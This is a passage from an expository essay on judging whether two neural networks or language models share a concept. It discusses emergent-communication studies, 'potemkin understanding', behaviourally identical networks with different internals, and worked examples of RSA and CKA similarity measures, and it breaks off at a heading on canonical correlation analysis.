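The agents learned the game in 96 of 100 training runs. In those runs, the Sender's and Receiver's representations matched each other almost perfectly, with an RSA score of 0.98, but each matched the input at only 0.33. In the four failed runs, their representations matched each other at 0.39 and matched the input more closely, at 0.58 for the Sender and 0.42 for the Receiver. Learning to communicate had made the agents' representations more similar to each other and less similar to the arrangement they started with.

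This new arrangement had little to do with the objects in the pictures. Two photographs of avocados had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the Sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. On average, pictures from the same category were less similar in the Sender than in the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. The agents still picked the right target 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In a second version of the game, the Receiver saw different photographs of the same two categories, so the Sender could not rely on details of a particular picture. Agents trained on this version scored 87 per cent on noise. Swapping the target in a pair of noise inputs changed the Sender's preferred symbol more than 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that the Sender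 was comparing the two inputs, as we might say "the brighter one", instead of naming what was in one of them.

The agents could have used objects in real photographs and some other cue in noise, so their success on noise doesn't by itself show that they ignored objects. The falling similarity within categories makes it less likely that they used them. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had extracted no information about concepts, which seems too strong for the second version of the game. In that version, the agents chose correctly on 83 per cent of new photographs even though the Sender and Receiver saw different beavers, so the symbols must have carried information about something that pictures of beavers have in common.

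Modern language models learn from far more than one game, and it would be surprising if they were this insensitive to objects. But these two agents shared something other than the concept of a beaver, and anyone who saw only their successful games would have thought they both had that concept. The score of 0.98 would have seemed to confirm it.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Unlike the Sender, a language model can define its words, but two models that both define a haiku correctly may still have different concepts of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people only because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write haikus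 that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

A keystone is a set of questions that people can all answer correctly only if they understand a concept. It is a valid test of a language model only if the model can misunderstand the concept in just the ways people can. Otherwise, the model could answer every question correctly and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

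They looked for it in seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- In classification, the model judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
- In generation, it produced an instance under certain constraints, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that included a particular word.
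- In editing, it changed an example so that the example became, or stopped being, an instance.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing. Guessing in a yes-or-no task is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make a rate of 1 mean guessing. The models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed at 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks.

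Mancoridis and colleagues didn't compare the models' mistakes with one another, but the error rates show that two models could share a definition and still disagree on many examples. Suppose A and B both define a concept correctly and each misclassifies 27 per cent of examples. They agree on every example if they make the same mistakes, on about 61 per cent if their mistakes are independent, and on only 46 per cent if they never make the same mistake.

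A follow-up test checked whether the models had a consistent but wrong concept or no consistent concept at all. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. The average for all models was 11 per cent. (The published scores are double these rates.) If GPT-4o didn't apply a stable concept of a slant rhyme, it makes little sense to ask whether it shared another system's concept.

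In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critic argues that a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critic also points out that the study had no human comparison group, and complains that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. The post takes this complaint too far by also halving the generation and editing rates, which the researchers never doubled. The missing comparison group is a more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make, but examples don't show how often people fail at these tasks. On different tasks, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem about cause and effect led people and language models to fail in similar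 ways.

Some of the failures may also have little to do with the concept. A model might write a good slant rhyme but forget to include the required word. For psychological biases, three psychologists judged Reddit posts and the majority view counted as the right answer, so a few of the supposed mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

The seven models are now old, and there doesn't seem to be a published rerun on 2026 models. The nearest recent evidence comes from *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which tested models on puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "above and below". A model had to infer a rule and apply it to several new cases. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 63 per cent accuracy, and models often failed to apply an inferred rule to every case. Larger models did better within each family, and the leading commercial systems are much larger than Qwen3.5-27B, so the gap between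 stating and applying may be narrower in those larger systems.

### The same outputs from different insides

In the cases so far, more testing could in principle have exposed the differences. A harder case for premise 3 is two networks that give the same output for every possible input but work differently inside.

Two networks can give the same outputs but differ in which concepts they represent as most similar. Suppose a hidden layer has two units and represents a penguin as (2, 1), a puffin as (2, 2) and a seal as (5, 1). The penguin is 1 away from the puffin and 3 away from the seal. Now multiply every weight leading into the second unit by ten and divide every weight leading out of it by ten. In many common networks, the next layer then receives the same input as before, so no output changes. But the representations are now (2, 10), (2, 20) and (5, 10). The penguin is 10 away from the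 puffin and still 3 away from the seal, so its nearest neighbour is now the seal.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in networks with one hidden layer and no step other than multiplying and adding. If W₁ stands for the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ for the weights out of it, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Let Q be any linear change to the hidden layer that can be undone, and let Q⁻¹ undo it. Then

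(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

so the output is the same but the hidden representation is Q times what it was. Inputs often also contain information that the task doesn't need, and the network can arrange this almost freely as long as the outgoing weights cancel its effect.

Braun and colleagues also showed that a more realistic network can keep giving the same labels when its representations change. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images so that, displayed together, they looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. Conversely, two networks can have identical representations but use them differently because their later layers differ.

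Real networks are unlikely to have representations unrelated to their task. Braun and colleagues found that requiring a network to resist small random errors in its weights pushed it towards representations that reflect the task, while requiring accuracy on new data or resistance to noisy inputs did not. Large activations magnify errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights magnify errors in the incoming ones. In the simple networks they studied, minimising both effects leaves only one possible pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Ordinary training seems to favour somewhat similar solutions, so matching outputs may often come with matching representations, but that has to be checked for each pair of systems.

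*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw identical-looking images but work differently inside. The difference arose in training, without anyone designing it. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws an image that is a complete record of what the network does. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the software bred new networks from them. After many generations, one of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull.

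The Picbreeder network's patterns are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate units control features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has no symmetrical pattern until its output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it produces a shapeless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits what should be one piece of information into several, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

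The comparison covers only a few images, and breeding by website visitors is a very unusual way to make a network. Two models that companies trained by similar methods could be much more alike. The evidence from large models is also only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of adding. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its answers alone don't show whether it had learned a single way of adding or had simply seen enough examples to cover both cases.

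### Is agreement in use enough?

Kumar and colleagues consider the obvious objection that if a network's picture of a skull looks right, it doesn't matter how the network draws it. The philosophical version of this objection is associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of a word to its use. If A and B agreed about penguins for every possible input and in every possible task, their concepts of a penguin could not differ.

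This reply works well for some of the cases above. Multiplying a few weights by ten and dividing others by ten hardly seems to change a network's concept of a penguin, even though it changes the distances. If "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" never lead to different answers, nobody who uses the system needs to know which concept it has. The reply also works for the hospital that wants independent readings of a scan, because two models that agree on every possible scan are not independent, whatever happens inside them.

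But the reply concerns complete agreement, which nobody can observe in a sizable system because there are too many possible inputs to check. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs, or about 10²³⁶. So the reply might save premise 3, but it doesn't support premise 2.

It also leaves open what counts as use. The two skull networks now produce the same output, but a small change to their weights would give one a new expression and ruin the other, so they would probably learn new faces differently. If use includes what a system would do after further training, matching outputs today are not enough to show that two systems share a concept. An interpretability researcher who has found the unit that controls the mouth in one network also can't expect to find it in the other. The internal difference matters to that researcher even if we don't call it a difference in concepts.

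### Different words for the same concept

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two systems have different concepts because their descriptions differ. If A labels pictures in English and B in French, A will label a penguin "penguin" and B will label it "manchot", even though they may group the animals identically. The French word that looks like a match, "pingouin", strictly means the razorbill, a black-and-white bird that can fly.

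To detect this, we can count how often each of A's labels occurs with each of B's. If "penguin" nearly always occurs with "manchot", and neither occurs much with other labels, the two are probably translations of each other. Five labels can be paired in 120 ways, and the best pairing may fit fairly well by luck, so we should choose the pairing using half of the pictures and test it on the other half.

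Differences in wording are harder to handle when one system leaves something out. *The Grounding Gap* found that two Gemma models had internal features for the categories of property in its experiments, although the models didn't use those categories as people do when listing properties. A system may also have the relevant concept but fail to retrieve a fact. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a model that can name a celebrity's parent often can't name the celebrity when given the parent. If the prompt contains both facts, the model can easily reverse them, so the failure comes from how it stores facts. Asking A only for the parent and B only for the celebrity could therefore make their concepts appear to differ when they don't.

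### Tests that separate the cases

Agreement between two systems is stronger evidence that they share a concept when systems with different concepts would be unlikely to agree. Three kinds of test can meet this condition using only the systems' outputs.

#### Applying the concept

After A and B have defined a concept, each should produce some examples and some near misses. Both systems then classify all the items in new conversations, without being told which system wrote which. A's judgements of its own items show how consistently it applies the concept, and B's judgements of the same items show how closely its use of the concept matches A's. If A rejects 5 per cent of its own examples and B rejects 40 per cent of them, the two are probably applying different concepts. But if A rejects 35 per cent of its own examples, a 40 per cent rejection rate from B is very little evidence that their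 concepts differ.

#### Boundary cases

It helps to write down a rival concept and look for inputs on which it gives a different answer. Suppose we suspect that B responds to ice when it says "penguin". Four kinds of picture are enough to test this:

| Picture | Answer if "penguin" depends on the animal | Answer if it depends on the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin on ice | yes | yes |
| Penguin on sand | yes | no |
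| Camel on ice | no | yes |
| Camel on sand | no | no |

Most ordinary photographs of these animals belong in the first and last rows, where the two concepts agree, so even a large random sample could fail to show the difference.

The systems themselves can suggest rivals. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models proposed counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and then repaired the definitions. Evaluators judged whether each counterexample showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow, or failed because the definition already handled the case or the scenario was unclear. To compare A with B, we could ask A for counterexamples to B's definition of a lie, and then ask both systems to classify them. We would need to discard the unclear ones first, because we would learn little about the systems' concepts of lying from disagreement about a confusing story.

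Tests should always mix boundary cases with clear ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a subtly wrong version of each, made by removing a qualifying phrase or replacing key words. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2, caught the wrong versions but also rejected many of the correct ones. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which often noticed a problem with a definition but accepted it anyway. Two models that tend to reject definitions will agree on most of the wrong versions, whether or not they understand the terms. Scoring the correct definitions separately would reveal this tendency.

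#### Noise inputs

A researcher can repeat the comparison with meaningless inputs, replacing pictures with random pixels and real words with invented ones. A question such as "Is a blicket a kind of florp?" has no right answer. Both systems must choose from fixed options. Otherwise, both may sensibly reply that the input is meaningless, which would count as agreement. If they still agree more often than they would by chance, the agreement comes from something other than the concept, such as a shared preference for "no".

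Applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how often the systems would agree if their concepts differed, which is hard to get, but the rate of agreement on noise gives a rough one. It will usually be too low, because real questions, unlike nonsense, contain familiar phrases that the systems may have learned to answer in the same way. Chance-level agreement on noise is therefore evidence only against biases that don't depend on the content. Scrambled photographs are a useful test between noise and real photographs, since they keep the colours and textures of the original but not the animal.

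## Choosing the inputs and recording the internal representations

A researcher who can record activations no longer has to infer from outputs how two systems represent penguins. But any similarity score depends on which inputs the researcher chooses and which activations they record, and a poor choice of either can make very different systems look alike.

### Inputs that make different systems look alike

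*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with two systems simple enough to write as formulas. Both represent each object as a point given by two numbers. One system compares objects by the straight-line distance between their points, and the other by the angle between the points as seen from zero. Birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1). These points are about 9.9 apart and lie in quite different directions, so both systems separate birds from bicycles, and their similarities correlate strongly. Dogs cluster around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (8, 8). These points are also about 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the system that uses angles can hardly separate them, and the correlation is low even though only the objects have changed.

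The researchers then showed that image-recognition networks can have the same problem. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 5,000 training images in each. They trained others on copies of the photographs with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. The first network labelled test images equally well with or without the pixel. The others learned to use only the pixel, so they labelled the test images perfectly when it was there and did about as well as guessing when it wasn't.

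For some of the pixel networks, the researchers chose the ten positions so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. The two sets of distances correlated above 0.90. On images with the pixel, these networks' RSA scores against the first network were close to the scores between two normally trained networks, even though the first network recognised objects and the pixel networks located a pixel. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances, and low for all the pixel networks when the images had no pixel.

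The team repeated the experiment with recordings from an area of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied on a five-by-five-pixel patch matched the recordings as well as networks trained on natural photographs. The supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference (p = 0.38). This comparison used only eight categories, which gives 28 distances, but the patch networks did at least as well when the researchers compared all 3,200 images separately.

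In both experiments, the researchers had deliberately copied one system's arrangement into the positions of the pixels or patches, and such copies might rarely arise by accident. To test this, they took six categories of picture from a study of the human brain and positioned the pixels without using the brain recordings. They put the pixels for people and animals close together and away from those for objects, and they kept the pixels for faces close to one another. Networks that relied on these pixels matched the human recordings as well as normal networks did (p = 0.65), while those with randomly positioned pixels scored lower.

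This result makes accidental matches quite plausible, because real categories also fall into groups of similar ones. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. A system that uses only texture could therefore produce much the same distances as one that uses only shape.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether this happened in any earlier study. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some evidence from real comparisons. They examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, and found that a good proportion of the score for the macaque recordings came from the images' backgrounds rather than the objects.

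### Similarity already present in the raw inputs

Two photographs of penguins on ice both contain many white pixels, so even a network with random weights will tend to place them close together. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this can make untrained networks look similar although they behave quite differently. To correct for it, we can compute the distances between the raw inputs as well, and remove whatever they predict about each system's distances. For correlations, the standard formula is

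adjusted score = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' distances, and a and b are each system's correlation with the raw inputs. If A and B correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 with the inputs, the adjusted score is 0.11 / 0.51, or about 0.22. Most of their agreement was already in the pictures. In Laakso and Cottrell's second colour experiment, by contrast, the networks' distances had little to do with their inputs, so the correction would barely change their scores.

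The correction is useful but limited. The 2022 paper applied a similar adjustment to a different similarity score, and two untrained networks still scored 0.43 afterwards. Pixel distances are also a crude measure of what two pictures have in common, and don't capture that both show ice. Text has no obvious raw distance, although we could count shared words. The correction can also remove real similarities between the systems, such as both grouping penguins by their black-and-white pattern, because that pattern is visible in the pixels. It makes sense to report the score with and without the correction.

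Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes unidentified confounds. They recommend comparing systems on more varied sets of inputs and running controlled experiments that change one feature at a time.

### How typical, and how many?

Models agree more about some inputs than others. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated many models' representations to bring them as close as possible to a common average, then measured how closely the models agreed on each new input. The models agreed most on typical, unambiguous photographs and least on cluttered or unusual ones. Among six-word sentences, agreement was highest for everyday scenes and lowest for technical statements and fragments. Using only typical photographs of penguins is therefore likely to make two systems look more alike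 than using a varied set would.

People's reactions may not be a good guide to which pictures are hard. Saha and colleagues found no significant relation between the models' agreement on a picture and how easily people recognised or named it. The models' labels were a better guide, because pictures they labelled differently tended to have less similar representations. A researcher can use the label comparison described earlier to find such pictures and include some in the collection.

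The number of inputs needed depends on the width of the layer, which is how many activations it has for each input. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can reach its maximum for unrelated random data when there are too few inputs for the width. By my calculation, two systems with 4,096 random activations per input would score about 0.98 on 100 inputs and 0.29 on 10,000. There is a corrected version of CKA, but it is still sensible to use more inputs than the layer has activations. This is particularly important when the comparison involves training a map from one system to the other, because a map from 4,096 activations can usually fit 100 inputs perfectly even if the systems have nothing in common.

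### Which layer?

Early layers of a language model mostly reflect which words are present. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared one model's representations of intact sentences with another's representations of altered ones. In the first layer, shuffled sentences matched the originals almost as well as unaltered sentences did, and better than paraphrases did. In deeper layers, paraphrases matched better than shuffled sentences. A study of the concept of a penguin, rather than just the word, should therefore look beyond the earliest layers.

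The final layers have a different drawback. They prepare the output, so in a model that predicts the next word, they may reflect the likely continuation of a sentence as much as its subject. Wu and Khosla used the penultimate layer for their main results. This choice is easy to apply to any model and doesn't depend on the scores, but the penultimate layers of two models may not serve comparable functions.

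A researcher can also match layers by relative depth, comparing layer 8 of a 16-layer model with layer 12 of a 24-layer one. Comparing every layer of A with every layer of B is the most informative option, and here it gives 384 scores. Reporting only the highest score would exaggerate the agreement. It is safer to choose the layers using half of the inputs and compute the final score on the other half.

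The researcher should also record activations at the same point within a layer and process them the same way. Many networks rescale activations between layers, and Wu and Khosla warn that scores computed before and after this step may not match. Even subtracting each unit's average activation can change which pairs of inputs seem most similar.

### One representation from many tokens

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a separate representation for every token. To compare whole sentences, we need one representation per sentence. There are three common ways to get it.

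Averaging over all the tokens works for almost any model. Wu and Khosla did this but left out special tokens, such as those marking the start of a text. Averaging can lose word order, so a sentence about a seal chasing a penguin may have almost the same average as one about a penguin chasing a seal, even if the model distinguishes the two events.

Using only the last token's representation suits models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2, because only that representation can depend on the whole sentence. But it may contain more information about the next word than about the sentence so far, and a final full stop can change it.

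The remaining option is to use only the tokens of the word we care about. This is the most direct way to study "penguin", but it can miss the context in left-to-right models. Such a model gives "penguin" identical representations in "The penguin dived" and "The penguin costume tore", because the words that differ come later. The context has to come before the word, as in "Near the fish swam a penguin". Models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides, don't have this problem.

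Two models may also split the same word differently. Suppose A reads "The penguin swam" as three tokens, while B reads it as four because it splits "penguin" into "pen" and "guin". If we pair the tokens by position, A's "swam" goes with B's "guin", and the comparison is meaningless. We should find the characters that make up "penguin" in the text and collect every token that includes any of them. We can then average B's representations of the two pieces, or use only the representation of the second, since a left-to-right model hasn't read the whole word until then. Using only words that both models keep whole is simpler, but it favours common words and may leave out rarer ones such as "razorbill".

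### Agreement among near neighbours

Wu and Khosla's study shows how much these choices matter. It compared 16 language models with public weights: eight that process text in both directions, two versions of GPT-2, and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The largest had about seven billion parameters.

Their first experiment tested whether models that agree about sentences in general also agree about very similar ones. Ordinary RSA can hide disagreements about similar inputs, as the lorry example showed. Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted RSA ranks all the distances in each model as usual, but computes the correlation using only pairs of near neighbours. It keeps a pair if either sentence is among the other's k nearest in at least one model. If k is large enough to include every pair, the result is the ordinary RSA score.

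In a simulation with 20 points in five groups, Wu and Khosla kept the arrangement within each group and moved the groups around. The neighbourhood score was 1.00 for small neighbourhoods, but the overall score was 0.14. When they instead kept the groups in place and shuffled the points within them, the score was −0.16 for the smallest neighbourhoods and 0.93 overall.

The language models looked more like the shuffled groups. On 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text, the average score over pairs of models was about 0.53 overall. It was about 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood contained 2,000 other sentences and near 0.10 when it contained 50.

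The figure of 0.10 probably makes the disagreement look worse than it is. A pair is kept if it is close in either model, so pairs that are far apart in both drop out, and any remaining pair that is far apart in A must be close in B. Two unrelated sets of distances would therefore score about −0.6 in very small neighbourhoods, rather than 0. Wu and Khosla also tried gradually reducing the weight of pairs as their distance in the two models grew. With that method, unrelated distances would score about 0, and agreement was still lower among near neighbours. The gap seems to be real, but its size depends on the method.

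### Sentences that share one property

Wu and Khosla's second experiment used groups of sentences that share a chosen property, rather than near neighbours, which are sentences that a model happens to place close together. For each of five properties, a language model wrote 150 sentences and 50 variations on each, and another language model checked them. Wu and Khosla computed RSA among the 50 variations in each group, averaged the results, and compared the average with RSA across the original sentences.

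| Sentences compared | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| Varied sentences | 0.48 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.50 |
| Same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Same context | 0.46 |
| Same relation between different people or things | 0.44 |
| Same syntactic form only | 0.33 |

Most of these scores are close to the score for varied sentences, so the models' agreement doesn't come only from separating very different topics. Wu and Khosla note that this is compatible with the low scores among near neighbours, because two sentences can mean the same thing and still have representations that are far apart in a model.

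The score of 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it appears. Fifty sentences that all mean the same thing differ mainly in wording, style and length, so the score must largely reflect similarities in how the models represent those features.

Sentences with the same syntactic form, such as "The penguin ate the fish" and "The lawyer signed the letter", had the lowest score at every depth. They differ in their content words, where we might hope to find shared concepts. The low score may be because some of the agreement across varied sentences comes from their form, and disappears when the form is always the same. Wu and Khosla didn't test this separately.

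### Altering the inputs for one model

To find out what the agreement depends on, Wu and Khosla developed counterfactual RSA. One model receives the intact sentences while the other also receives altered ones:

1. Record A's representations of the intact sentences and compute the distance between every two sentences.
2. Record B's representations of the same sentences and of an altered version of each.
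3. For every two different sentences, compute B's distance from the intact version of one to the altered version of the other.
4. Correlate these distances with A's distances from step 1.
5. Subtract this score from the ordinary RSA score.

If the alteration makes no difference to B, the score stays the same. A large drop in the score means the alteration disturbs something the agreement depends on.

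The researchers tried four kinds of alteration, with 750 pairs of sentences for each. Three had almost no effect: reversing who did what to whom (for example, by swapping the president and the doctor in "The president advised the doctor"), changing the structure of embedded clauses, and reversing the order of two sentences. The fourth, changing the logical scope, for example from "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle", reduced the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

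Wu and Khosla take this as a sign that the models' shared arrangement reflects the logical meaning of the sentences. A fall of this size would make sense if the collection contains both negative and positive statements and the models keep them apart. Altering a statement would then move it into the opposite group, far from the sentences it had been close to.

Replacing "nobody" with "a person" also changes the words, which could explain part of the fall in agreement. But changing words can't be enough on its own, because some alterations to embedded clauses did that too and had little effect. The fall also grew from the first layer to the middle of the network, which suggests that later processing contributed to it. Wu and Khosla acknowledge that each alteration may change several things at once, so the test shows that the agreement is sensitive to the change but not exactly why.

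Averaging over tokens may partly explain why reversing the president and the doctor has a small effect. Both versions contain the same words, and averaging can hide a difference that the model represents at individual words. Repeating the test with the last token instead of the average is worthwhile if such differences matter.

In a further experiment, paraphrasing reduced the score only from 0.47 to 0.44, while shuffling the words reduced it to 0.22, so the shared arrangement depends on more than the words alone. It doesn't depend entirely on meaning, though, because the score was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words. Without such a comparison, someone might mistake a score of 0.31 for evidence of shared concepts.

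All the sentences were in English, and much larger models may behave differently.

### A set of inputs for "penguin"

The earlier test of whether B responds to ice instead of penguins used four kinds of picture. To compare two image models' representations, we can extend it to ten animals (including penguins, puffins, razorbills, ducks, seals and camels), each shown in ten settings (such as ice, sand and grass). With ten pictures of each combination, there are 1,000 pictures in total.

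If A places two pictures close together only when they show the same animal, and B only when they show the same setting, their RSA score on the 1,000 pictures would be about −0.01. The score would be 1 if every animal appeared only in its usual setting. Photographs of unusual combinations, such as camels on ice, are hard to find, so we would have to create them by editing. We should edit the ordinary combinations in the same way, because otherwise the systems could respond to signs of editing.

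The table shows how to use these pictures along with some others.

| Inputs | Comparison | Sign that the concepts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours: penguins, puffins, razorbills and ducks | RSA for these animals alone | A low score, despite a high score for all ten animals |
| Boundary cases: chicks, toy penguins and people in penguin costumes | Whether each picture lies closer to typical penguins or to something else | The same picture lies with the penguins in A but not in B |
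| Animals in every setting | Whether distances follow the animal or the setting | They follow the animal in A and the setting in B |
| Ordinary photographs, altered for one system | Counterfactual RSA | Changing the setting lowers the score when B sees the altered pictures but not when A does |

The counterfactual test should start with ordinary photographs, because A and B need to agree before an alteration can reduce their agreement. Suppose we have equal numbers of photographs of penguins on ice, camels on sand and parrots among leaves. We show A the originals and give B altered versions in which the penguins stand on sand, the camels among leaves and the parrots on ice. If B relies on the animal, the score stays at 1. If B relies on the setting, the score falls to about −0.5, because B treats the altered penguins as camels, for example. We then swap the roles of A and B, because each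 run shows only what affects the system that sees the altered pictures.

We should also keep the settings and change the animals. If this doesn't change the representations in either system, the layers we chose may not contain the concept, and agreement between the systems is only weak evidence that they share a concept of penguins. For language models, changing "no penguin can fly" to "every penguin can fly" would be a similar check, since changes of this kind had the largest effect in Wu and Khosla's study.

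## Similarity measures and what each one ignores

Recording the activations gives one table of numbers per system, with a row for each shared input and a column for each unit. A similarity measure turns the two tables into a single score. More than thirty such measures exist, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same two tables because each is designed to ignore some kinds of difference.

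An example small enough to work by hand shows how the main measures behave. Models A and B have two units each, so each represents an input as a point with two coordinates.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Penguin | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Trout | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Truck | (3, 4) | (6, 0) |

The truck is far from the animals in both models, but the penguin is closest to the robin in A and closest to the trout in B. Checking whether the models share the concept of a penguin requires a measure that reveals this difference.

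### Representational similarity analysis

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes RSA's table of distances as showing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Four inputs make six pairs. For the rank-based version of RSA, we number the pairs in each model from closest (1) to furthest (6).

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B | Squared difference in rank |
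|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 | 2 | 1 |
| Penguin and trout | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Robin and trout | 3.00 | 3 | 4.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Trout and truck | 4.00 | 4 | 7.21 | 6 | 4 |
| Penguin and truck | 4.47 | 5 | 6.71 | 5 | 0 |
| Robin and truck | 5.00 | 6 | 6.00 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With m pairs and no ties, the score is

1 − 6 × 10 / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71.

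The penguin's change of neighbour accounts for only 2 of the 10. The other 8 come from the models' disagreement about whether the truck is closer to the trout or to the robin, which matters little when comparing how they represent penguins. If the models had agreed about the truck, the score would have been 0.94, even though the penguin would still have been closest to a different animal in each.

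This version of RSA gives the same score if we rotate, mirror, shift or uniformly enlarge either space, or change the distances in any way that keeps their order. If we instead correlate the distances themselves, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their colour networks, the score here is 0.82. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini measured how strongly two inputs' activations correlate across units instead of the straight-line distance between them. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists that version as sensitive to rotation. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state how they measured the distances and how they compared them.

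### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into wide use for comparing neural networks. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y are the two tables of activations after centring, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. We can compute it in four steps:

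1. Centre each table by subtracting every unit's average. In A the averages are 1.75 and 1, so the penguin moves from (1, 0) to (−0.75, −1).
2. For each unit of A and each unit of B, multiply their values for every input and add up the products. The four sums are 7.5, 2.75, 18 and −7, and their squares add up to 436.8.
3. Do the same within each model. A's sums are 6.75, 5, 5 and 12, which gives ‖XᵀX‖ = 15.48. B's are 27, −10.5, −10.5 and 12.75, which gives ‖YᵀY‖ = 33.35.
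4. Divide: 436.8 / (15.48 × 33.35) = 0.85.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that step 2 gives the same total as multiplying each pair of inputs' inner product in A by the same pair's inner product in B, then summing over all pairs. CKA therefore compares relations between inputs, as RSA does. The neuroscientist Alex Williams says in *Mind over metrics*, an article for The Transmitter, that the two methods are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. The gap between 0.71 and 0.85 comes from choices such as ranking and centring, so the two scores are not independent evidence.

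Nearly three quarters of the 436.8 comes from a single sum, the 18, which pairs A's vertical axis with B's horizontal axis. These are the axes that separate the truck from the animals. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most, and here the truck produces most of the variation. If we move the truck ten times further from the animals, to (3, 40) in A and (60, 0) in B, CKA rises to almost exactly 1. The rank version of RSA stays at 0.71, because no pair changes rank. A few unusual inputs in a real collection could have the same effect, so it is worth recomputing CKA without the inputs furthest from the rest.

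A variant of CKA replaces the inner product with exp(−d²/2σ²), which falls quickly as the distance d between two inputs grows. A small σ puts more weight on close pairs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a small σ also made the scores depend more on which images the researchers used, and that the scores became stable only with about 30,000 images instead of 10,000.

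*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can also underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as a layer that compresses an image and one that expands it. In such cases, the study therefore discussed only how the scores changed, not the scores themselves.

### Canonical correlation analysis

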